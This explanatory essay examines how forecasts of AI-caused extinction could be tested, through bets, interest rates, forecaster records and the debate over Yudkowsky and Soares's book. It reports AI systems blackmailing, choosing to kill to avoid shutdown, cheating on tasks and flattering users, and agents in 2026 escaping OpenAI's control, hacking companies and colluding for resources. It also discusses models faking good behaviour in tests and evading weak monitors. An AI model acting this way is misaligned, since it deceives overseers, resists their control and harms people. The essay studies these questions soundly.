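People also bet for reasons other than profit. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn says that a smaller sum would not have had the same impact, and that he has offered to bet up to $250,000. Grilo wanted to raise money for animal welfare. If part of the reward is publicity, the odds are weaker evidence of what the bettors believe.

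What the bets test depends on their exact wording. Under the terms in Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the world has not ended if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan would therefore win if an AI took control of everything and left a few thousand people alive. The bet depends on the arrival date, the lag and the deadliness together, so a win for Caplan wouldn't show which of them Yudkowsky misjudged.

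The other two bets leave extinction out or mix it with other outcomes. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, either kind of change counts, and Caplan himself judges whether it has plausibly happened. A win for Karnofsky would be evidence that powerful AI had arrived, but it wouldn't be evidence that the AI was deadly.

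In the newest bet, made in August 2026 and described in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side stakes $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if fast growth has a 20% chance. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so that a recovery from a deep recession can't win the bet. The bet tests whether AI arrives and transforms the economy by 2033. It could also give a little evidence about the lag, because an economy growing that fast could much sooner build the factories and robots an AI would need. But someone who expected an AI to kill everyone before it showed up in the growth figures would have no reason to join MacAskill's side.

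### Interest rates

Bets involve a handful of people, while bond markets involve millions. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates should show whether investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be much richer soon. Both groups would rather borrow and spend now, so interest rates after inflation should rise in either case. In a standard economic model,

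r = ρ + h + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the growth of consumption per person. The last number, γ, measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

With 1% impatience, no extinction risk, 1.5% growth and a γ of 1, the real interest rate is 2.5%. Adding a 5% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 7.5%, and so does increasing growth to 6.5% instead. A high rate alone could therefore reflect either expected extinction or expected rapid growth. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect either outcome within about thirty years, because long-term real rates were far below such levels when they wrote.

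The argument shows what investors believe, and they could be wrong or could not have thought about extinction. It is harder here than in most markets for people who know better to profit from other investors' mistakes and so correct prices. A trader who expects extinction can borrow and spend, but banks limit how much one person can borrow. The trader can also bet that bond prices will fall, but this pays off only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money.

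Interest rates also move for unrelated reasons, such as government deficits or demand for safe investments. AI could push them down for a while if workers who fear for their jobs save more. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term American bond yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a model like the one above, this means that investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. That would surprise anyone who thinks each new model brings extinction or rapid growth closer, though the sample was small and ended before the fastest progress.

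Once other causes had been ruled out, a large rise in real interest rates would be evidence that investors expected transformative AI soon, but it would not show whether they expected to survive it.

### The records of the forecasters

Another way to judge a long-range forecast is to see how well the same people predict nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with the Persuasion Tournament, whose AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at about eight times the superforecasters' figure. Neither group was much more accurate about the following three years, so the comparison gave readers no reason to prefer one group's long-range estimates.

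The two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The Institute found no clear relationship between the accuracy of people's short-run forecasts and how much long-run extinction risk they expected.

Later forecasts erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey of predictions about AI progress in 2025, and the AI Futures Project cites two of its results. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half as much revenue as they did. Whether the respondents seem too optimistic about AI therefore depends on which measure a reader checks.

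Such records are evidence of how well people predict capabilities and sales, so they help in judging forecasts of when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone can be excellent at predicting capabilities and sales without knowing what a superintelligence would do. The superforecasters' mistake about the Mathematical Olympiad is a reason to expect dangerous AI sooner than they did, but a much weaker reason to reject their view of how dangerous it will be.

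### Questions that would change people's minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has also used a method called conditional trees to look for near-term questions that bear on the long-term risk of extinction. Experts name events that could happen within a few years and would change their estimate of that risk, then say by how much.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives AI-caused extinction by 2100 a 5% chance. They think there is a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI system will secretly copy itself to computers its makers don't control. If that happens, their estimate will rise to 15%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 2.5%. The numbers fit together, because

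0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%

This question is worth asking. A question is barely worth asking if its answer would move the estimate only to 5.5% or 4.9%, even if many people find it interesting.

The Institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and got 75 questions from them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their forecasts of extinction by 2100. On average, the questions that will have answers by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. That gap may be due as much to the popular questions, many of which concern matters such as benchmark scores, as to the quality of the Institute's questions.

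Conditional trees can test more than the arrival date, because experts can choose events that reveal how AI systems behave when they have a chance to escape control. They also make it harder to explain away bad news. If forecasters had written down in 2025 what they would conclude from a large hack by AI agents, the attack on Hugging Face would have tested them. Without such a record, pessimists and optimists can interpret the attack to fit their existing views, as either a confirmation or a minor incident.

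The method relies on people knowing how they would react. A skeptic may expect to be alarmed by an AI that copies itself, then see it happen and decide that it wasn't so serious. The estimates also show only that forecasters think the event is a sign of extinction, not that it is one. No near-term question about the lag would be as easy to settle as a question about benchmarks, because the lag begins only when superintelligence exists.

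### Forecasts meant to prevent themselves

Many people who publish alarming dates hope to be wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, but they also wanted to start a conversation about steering toward a better future. If that conversation leads to a treaty, the scenario will become less accurate.

Suppose a forecaster gives extinction by 2036 a 60% chance if nobody halts AI development. In 2028 governments agree to a halt, it holds, and humanity is still alive in 2037. Humanity's survival doesn't count against the forecast, because the condition was never met, and a bet on the forecast would be void. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made all its arrival dates conditional on no halt, so a halt in early 2027 would leave its forecast for that year untested.

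A forecast without the condition, such as Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade, has to allow for the chance that people stop in time. If they do, he can't treat the forecast as void, but he always thought survival was more likely. The Caplan-Yudkowsky bet makes no exception for a halt either. If a treaty in 2028 prevents extinction, Yudkowsky still owes Caplan the money.

The excuse is easy to abuse because companies often delay models and governments often pass laws, and a forecaster whose date has passed could claim that any of these events explains why the forecast failed. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which leaves room for argument about what is substantial. Forecasters could settle this in advance, for example by saying that the condition fails if the leading companies use less than half the forecasted computing power for at least six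 months.

Even after a halt, milestones forecast for earlier dates can still be checked. A forecaster who expected AI to do most AI research by the middle of 2027 would be wrong if that hadn't happened by then, even if a treaty halted development that December. The Project's model now also simulates how cuts in computing power would slow progress. After a partial slowdown, someone could enter the computing power that companies actually used into the model and check whether AI improved as much as it predicts. If so, the original date for superintelligence would be more credible, although it would not have been tested directly.

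## What would test the conditional claim

The direct way to test the claim in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is to build a superintelligence with current methods and see whether anyone survives. If the claim is true, this test would kill everyone. Waiting is safer but can't settle the question, because the claim has no deadline.

A dated test can still be useful for other purposes. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people worried about AI should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically the same as it did in June 2025. Valentine suspected that AGI would still seem just around the corner, and compared the proposal to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level. The condition looks unlikely to be met, since AI agents hacked other companies in the summer of 2026.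 Even if it were met, it would be evidence only against the dates the worried people had predicted.

A claim can be too dangerous to test directly and still have consequences that people can check. Yudkowsky and Soares compare their title to a warning about a vial of poison, and a chemist can identify what is in a vial without drinking it. Their argument depends on how training shapes an AI's goals and how well engineers understand the result, and people can study both in existing AIs. Some critics think no observation short of building a superintelligence could make the claim more or less likely, which would be a more serious problem than being too dangerous to test directly.

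### The charge of untestability

Barnett and colleagues made the charge most fully in November 2025. They argue that the book makes a claim about existing training methods, which companies have already used to produce many models. A correct theory of what those methods do to an AI's goals should therefore predict something about these models. If it predicts only what future superintelligences will do, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not ask for evidence from an unfriendly superintelligence that already exists, which they agree would be unreasonable.

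They also think the theory makes a natural prediction that has failed. Millions of people use AI models every day in situations that never came up in training, and developers often give the models new tools and abilities. If training produced alien goals, they argue, people should catch models plotting to kill everyone, and this rarely if ever happens. A theory can't be both unfalsifiable and already refuted, but their third complaint connects the other two by saying that Yudkowsky and Soares refuse to accept the failed prediction as theirs.

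According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares neither foresaw language models nor predicted that such capable AI would be easy to make friendly. The critics say that whenever new evidence seemed to go against the two, they answered that their theories had always been compatible with it. The critics leave open whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims or had made vague ones to begin with, but call the method closer to theology than to science. They contrast it with the belief that the Earth is flat, which they consider false but at least grounded in observations.

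The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* made a philosophical version of the complaint in November 2026. It accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of retreating from predicting that AI will develop malign intentions to claiming that it doesn't matter whether AI has intentions at all. As evidence, it quotes their book on whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win: "That's between you and your dictionary." The essay argues that the answer matters because a conscious AI would behave differently.

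Even if this is a retreat, it makes the theory easier to test. There is no agreed test for consciousness, but anyone can check whether a program keeps working toward an outcome after its first plan is blocked.

### The six kinds of behavior

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing models. In the book's online supplement, they list six cases to support the view that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness":

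- Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, resorted to blackmail, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
- Several AI models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model, regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, became wildly antisemitic and called itself "MechaHitler".
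- ChatGPT flattered its users to an extreme degree after an update.
- Language models drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

The authors say these cases look just like what a theory of alien drives predicts. They contrast that theory with the theory that making AIs nice is easy, which they say the companies are eager to promote.

Barnett and colleagues read the list as evidence for the opposite conclusion, because they consider all six behaviors rare, recognizably human and correctable. They point out that even Grok's antisemitism is human, since Hitler was a real person. They do take some of the cases seriously, and think the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating, but they think these fall far short of extinction.

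S.K., a LessWrong user, annotated the whole essay with objections. One is that some AI behavior has no obvious human counterpart. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about it on Reddit, and S.K. sees a related quirk in two Claude models. Another objection concerns Grok, which posed as Hitler after an xAI employee apparently told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could support them. Barnett and colleagues dismiss strange behavior that appears only in response to hostile inputs, because they see no reason to expect a superintelligence to face them. S.K. replies that Grok had not been given hostile inputs and that almost no ordinary person would have responded to the instruction as it did.

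S.K. also doubts that AIs having the same drives as people would be very reassuring, since aligning them could then be as hard as it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis.

The list is fairly good evidence that it isn't easy to make AIs nice. It is much weaker evidence about whether their drives are alien or human, because either kind could lead a model to cheat or blackmail someone. The spirals are the best candidate for something alien, though models could be imitating mystical text, since people have written plenty of it.

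Cheating by trained systems was also known long before language models, as a commenter on the forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay pointed out in reply to people who credit Yudkowsky with predicting it. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle toward a target but forgot to penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles near its starting point and collected the reward on every lap. In 2004, a Lego robot that earned rewards for staying on a track learned to drive back and forth along one straight stretch. Nearly everyone who knew the field could have expected trained systems to exploit badly chosen rewards, so a theory gains little support from predicting that language models would too.

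### Why the theory predicts friendly models

The main reply to the charge is that Barnett and colleagues picked the wrong prediction. Astral Codex Ten's review of the book uses the book's imaginary chatbot, Mink, to explain what the theory predicts instead. A company trains Mink to keep users chatting, and it ends up wanting something odd, such as conversations with artificial partners who send it strings of nonsense. While Mink is weak, it tells the company that it wants good chats with humans, because that answer keeps the company happy. Mink might not even know that this is false, just as someone who has never heard of opioids will sincerely say that they want ordinary things and not heroin. Mink pursues what it really wants only once it is superintelligent.

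S.K. similarly argues that no existing model could survive without people or take control, so a model would gain nothing by trying to destroy humanity. On this view, both sides should have predicted that there would be no murderous plots in 2025, so the absence of such plots isn't evidence for either side.

This reply works, but if friendly behavior isn't evidence against the theory because the theory predicts it, it isn't evidence for the theory either, because the critics also predict it. That leaves Yudkowsky and Soares with their list of lapses as evidence. The probabilities a theory gives to all the possible results must also add up to 100%, so a theory that is compatible with every result can't make every result likely. The more confidently someone says after a lapse that they expected it, the more a long period without lapses should have made them doubt the theory.

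A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay defends arguments that make no early predictions. The commenter argues that if there are good logical reasons to think a dangerous behavior won't appear until AI is very capable, it is silly to object that nobody has seen it yet. The commenter also complains that when researchers do produce such behavior in an experiment, people dismiss it because it was induced or because the setting was too simple. That complaint is fair, and it means that optimists can also protect their view from every result, by dismissing alarming behavior in a laboratory as artificial and treating it elsewhere as a bug that someone will fix.

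Astral Codex Ten adds that people demand more proof of an AI disaster than of other problems. Some refuse to consider one without a mathematical model of exactly when and why it would happen, yet worry about AI's effect on social trust without any such model. But the reviewer admits to ignoring many speculative dangers until firmer evidence appears, as most people do. This habit prevented a harsher response to the overpopulation scare but left the United States unprepared for COVID. The reviewer thinks the book would have been more convincing if it had explained why AI should be an exception.

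Participants in the forum discussion also disagreed about what the theory is. One thought it didn't need "alien" goals, since human-like ones would be dangerous enough. Another answered that this would be a new argument and no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's. Evidence that models have human-like motives would count against the book's version but would hardly affect the revised one. Someone who switched between the two after seeing the evidence would make the theory untestable.

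### The events of 2026

MIRI marked the book's first anniversary in September 2026 with *One Year Closer*, a post by Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien. They describe a year that began with AI agents doing programming tasks that take a person hours. By March, Anthropic had a model called Mythos that could hack as well as a national government's experts, and in April it started a project to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. In May, agents at OpenAI began to escape the company's control and get onto the internet. In July the agents hacked other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. OpenAI did not disclose its case until the end of July, and Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien complain that the company was not fully open even then.

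The post repeats the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of several secret AI "civilizations" that rose and fell over the summer. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on their tasks, gain resources and internet access, and investigate their own mortality. They argued, chose leaders and sometimes sacrificed themselves for the group.

MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarizes the findings of independent investigators from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents, many more than the 700 that attacked Hugging Face, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 very long transcripts with the help of other AI agents, which repeatedly left out evidence, made mistakes and stated their conclusions too confidently. The investigators made some of their most important findings only after OpenAI supplied more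 complete data.

Someone who accepts the book's argument will see agents that sought resources and secrecy although nobody had trained them to. The public demonstration gave Soares some hope but did not change his conclusion.

Skeptics accept that the events happened but dispute how they are described. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorses a comment by the consciousness researcher Anil Seth. Seth agrees that the agents did unexpectedly bad things and that companies have to get much better at testing and containing them, but he objects to Patel's language. Readers who hear of a civilization studying its own mortality will think of creatures with motives, rather than an engineering fault in software that went beyond its task.

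Barnett and colleagues wrote their essay before any of this happened. The events clearly fit their theory's long middle period, when AIs can sometimes resist control. But they also expected people to correct problems during that period, and the summer's events were less encouraging on that point. About two months passed between the first escapes and the attacks, and new groups of agents kept appearing after earlier ones had gone. This repetition is evidence that correction is hard if OpenAI's staff had noticed the first group and tried to prevent another, but it is mainly evidence of poor monitoring if they hadn't noticed.

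In September, OpenAI held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #188* that alignment failures forced the decision. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Pessimists can point out that the company's newest methods had produced a worse-behaved model, and optimists can point out that the tests caught the problem before the public got access.

In October, researchers reported that individual neurons in a neural network mostly have a single meaning that people can understand, and that labeling them one by one is feasible. Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, thought the first reactions were exaggerated but still called the result excellent news that substantially lowered the estimated difficulty of the problem. Knowing what each neuron represents is still far from knowing the whole network's goals, but it would give researchers a much better starting point than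 they had when the book came out.

### How much an incident should change anyone's mind

Two theories make the comparison easier. On the pessimistic theory, current methods give AIs goals that would be fatal in a superintelligence. On the optimistic theory, AIs will misbehave along the way, but companies will find and fix the causes in time. Suppose a serious incident with AI agents in 2026 had a 90% chance on the pessimistic theory and a 60% chance on the optimistic one. The incident then multiplies the odds of the pessimistic theory by

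0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5

A reader who gave the pessimistic theory a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, should now give it odds of 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. A reader who started at 5% should now be at about 7%. Both should be a little more worried but still think the theory is probably false.

A year without a serious incident would have changed the readers' estimates more. The chance of such a year was 10% on the pessimistic theory and 40% on the optimistic one, so the odds in favor of the pessimistic theory would have fallen to a quarter of what they were, and the first reader's estimate would have dropped from 20% to about 6%. On these numbers, 2026 could have produced strong evidence against the pessimistic theory, even though its correct prediction added little support.

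Related incidents are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones. Three independent incidents with the same probabilities would multiply the odds by almost 3.4 and raise the first reader's estimate to 46%. But the summer's incidents involved similar models and similar weaknesses in oversight. After the first escape at OpenAI, a second was very likely under both theories, so it should have changed the reader's estimate much less than the first did.

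Some people changed their minds by far more than this. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), a report from a conference of AI researchers, executives and activists, mentions the leader of an AI laboratory who said that the attack on Hugging Face had substantially increased his fear of losing control. Such a large change can be reasonable. If he had given such an attack a 5% chance if the optimistic theory was true and a 90% chance if it was false, the attack should have multiplied his odds against the theory by 18. The number depends on how surprising the attack was to an optimist, and people inside the companies may have trusted their safeguards more than outsiders did.

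Feelings can also change more than the evidence requires. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, someone who was "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book describes how the incident made the danger feel real. They had found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but had done little in response. For someone like this, the incident may have been more a reason to act on the probability they already had in mind than to raise it.

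### Observations that would tell the theories apart

A useful test needs a possible result that one theory makes likely and the other unlikely. The premises of the book's argument need different tests.

| Premise | Results that would weaken it | Results that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers don't understand the AIs they grow. | Researchers read a model's goals from its internals and correctly predict what it will do. | Methods that work on one generation of models fail on the next. |
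| Training does not reliably produce the intended goals. | Trained values hold when models get more power and think nobody is watching. | Models behave worse as they get more power. |
| Most goals leave no room for humans. | Models with unintended goals still give something up to protect people. | Models sacrifice people whenever it helps with a task. |
| A superintelligence would win. | Weak monitors keep containing AIs much more capable than they are. | Containment fails even when the AI is only slightly more capable. |
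| Alignment has to work on the first try. | Failures start small, and repairs still work in more capable models. | Old failures return in more capable models, in forms that are harder to detect. |

Researchers could test the first premise with models whose goals they know. One team trains ten models, gives some of them a secret goal, and hands them to a second team that can inspect the models' internals but not their training data. If the second team finds nearly all the secret goals without false alarms, the method works on those models. It would also have to work on more capable models, and on models that had learned about the method and had a reason to defeat it.

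The second premise is harder to test because a falling rate of bad behavior could mean that models have better values or that they are better at recognizing tests. S.K. thinks the best current models can probably detect when they are being tested. Behavior during real work is more informative, and the summer's incidents are scientifically valuable mainly for that reason. Companies could record how often models break rules as the models get access to more money, computers and people. If violations fell from one in a thousand tasks to one in a million while that access grew, the book's account of training would look much less plausible.

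Another test would be to observe what models seek without instructions. Barnett and colleagues should expect interests that people recognize, while Yudkowsky and Soares should expect at least some that make no sense to anyone. More obsessions like the one with spirals would support the book's argument, especially if they differed between companies' models, because imitation of the same human writing could not easily explain the differences.

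Existing models provide much less evidence about whether a superintelligence would leave people enough resources to survive. They depend on humans for electricity and repairs, and none has had to choose between human lives and a large share of the world's resources. A model that gives up points on a task to protect a stranger provides a little evidence, but much less is at stake.

Whether a superintelligence would win depends partly on gaps in ability, and researchers can test small gaps. They can set a weaker AI to guard a stronger one, widen the gap step by step, and record how often the guard catches a planted act of sabotage. A success rate that stayed near 100% over a wide range of gaps would support the idea of using cheap models to monitor expensive ones. The analysts that overlooked evidence in the Hugging Face transcripts count slightly against it, although reading the records of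 hundreds of agents afterward is a different task from watching one agent at work.

The "first try" premise depends on the length of the middle period, when AIs can cause serious trouble but can't take over, because that length determines how many failures people get to see and fix. MIRI expects AI to pass through the human range quickly and cites Go, where within a year AI went from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. Gioino reports that Soares also expects a real escaped AI to move faster than the one in the book's story. If the middle period instead lasts many years, companies will have far more practice than the book allows for. Detection time is another useful measure, and it would be encouraging if companies caught the next group of runaway agents within two hours rather than two months.

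### The limit that deception sets

A pessimist can answer nearly all these results by saying that the AI was pretending. Suppose a reader is 95% sure of the pessimistic theory, which is odds of 19 to 1. The reader also thinks that if the theory is true, there is an even chance that AIs will behave perfectly in every test until they are able to win. A perfect record then has at least a 50% chance under the pessimistic theory and at most a 100% chance under the optimistic one, so it favors optimism by at most 2 to 1, however many tests the AIs pass. The reader's odds fall no lower than 9.5 to 1, which is still about 90% sure.

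A way to detect pretense would raise this limit. If researchers could read goals from a model's internals and catch nine out of ten pretending AIs, the chance of a perfect record under the pessimistic theory would drop to about 5%, assuming that AIs that don't pretend would fail at least one test. A perfect record could then favor optimism by up to 20 to 1 and lower the same reader's estimate from 95% to about 49%.

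Progress in reading neural networks could therefore change more minds than any number of behavioral tests. It would also make the book's claim harder to test once a superintelligence existed. If researchers learned to read goals reliably, built a superintelligence and survived, Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly say that their claim covered only AI built with something like present understanding. So critics have reason to ask them beforehand how much new understanding would make the claim no longer apply.

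### What people say would change their minds

Yudkowsky and Soares offered their list of misbehaving models as evidence that training produces alien drives. They are therefore committed to treating a long period without serious lapses in the companies' models as evidence against that claim, though they could argue about how long it would have to be. Barnett and colleagues call hidden malicious motives implausible because there is "no specific evidence" of them, which implies that specific evidence would matter. The agents at OpenAI hid what they were doing, but they aimed to cheat on tasks and gain resources. Barnett and colleagues already expected cheating, so they would probably want to see an AI making longer-term plans against people.

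Nvidia's Jensen Huang treats alignment as an engineering problem and expects AI companies to solve it. Chips have to be safe and work every time, and Mowshowitz writes that Huang turns into a "safety hawk" as soon as he considers that the companies might be unable to make AI meet the same standard. If a model failed its alignment tests year after year, whatever its makers tried, Huang should change his view substantially.

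A forum commenter on Barnett and colleagues' essay would worry if a single AI agent had more power than all humans and all other AI agents combined, and puts the chance of this within ten years below 0.001%. This would come far too late to be a useful test, because people who had waited for it could no longer stop the AI. A useful warning sign has to be one that can appear while the AI is still weak enough to stop.

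In the Lawfare review of the book, Kraus doubts that Yudkowsky and Soares can ever settle how hard alignment is or whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity. The same doubt applies to their critics. But a government doesn't need a conclusive answer to decide whether to allow the next, more capable model. Before that model's training ends, the government could ask both sides to write down what results they expect from its tests and how likely they think each result is.
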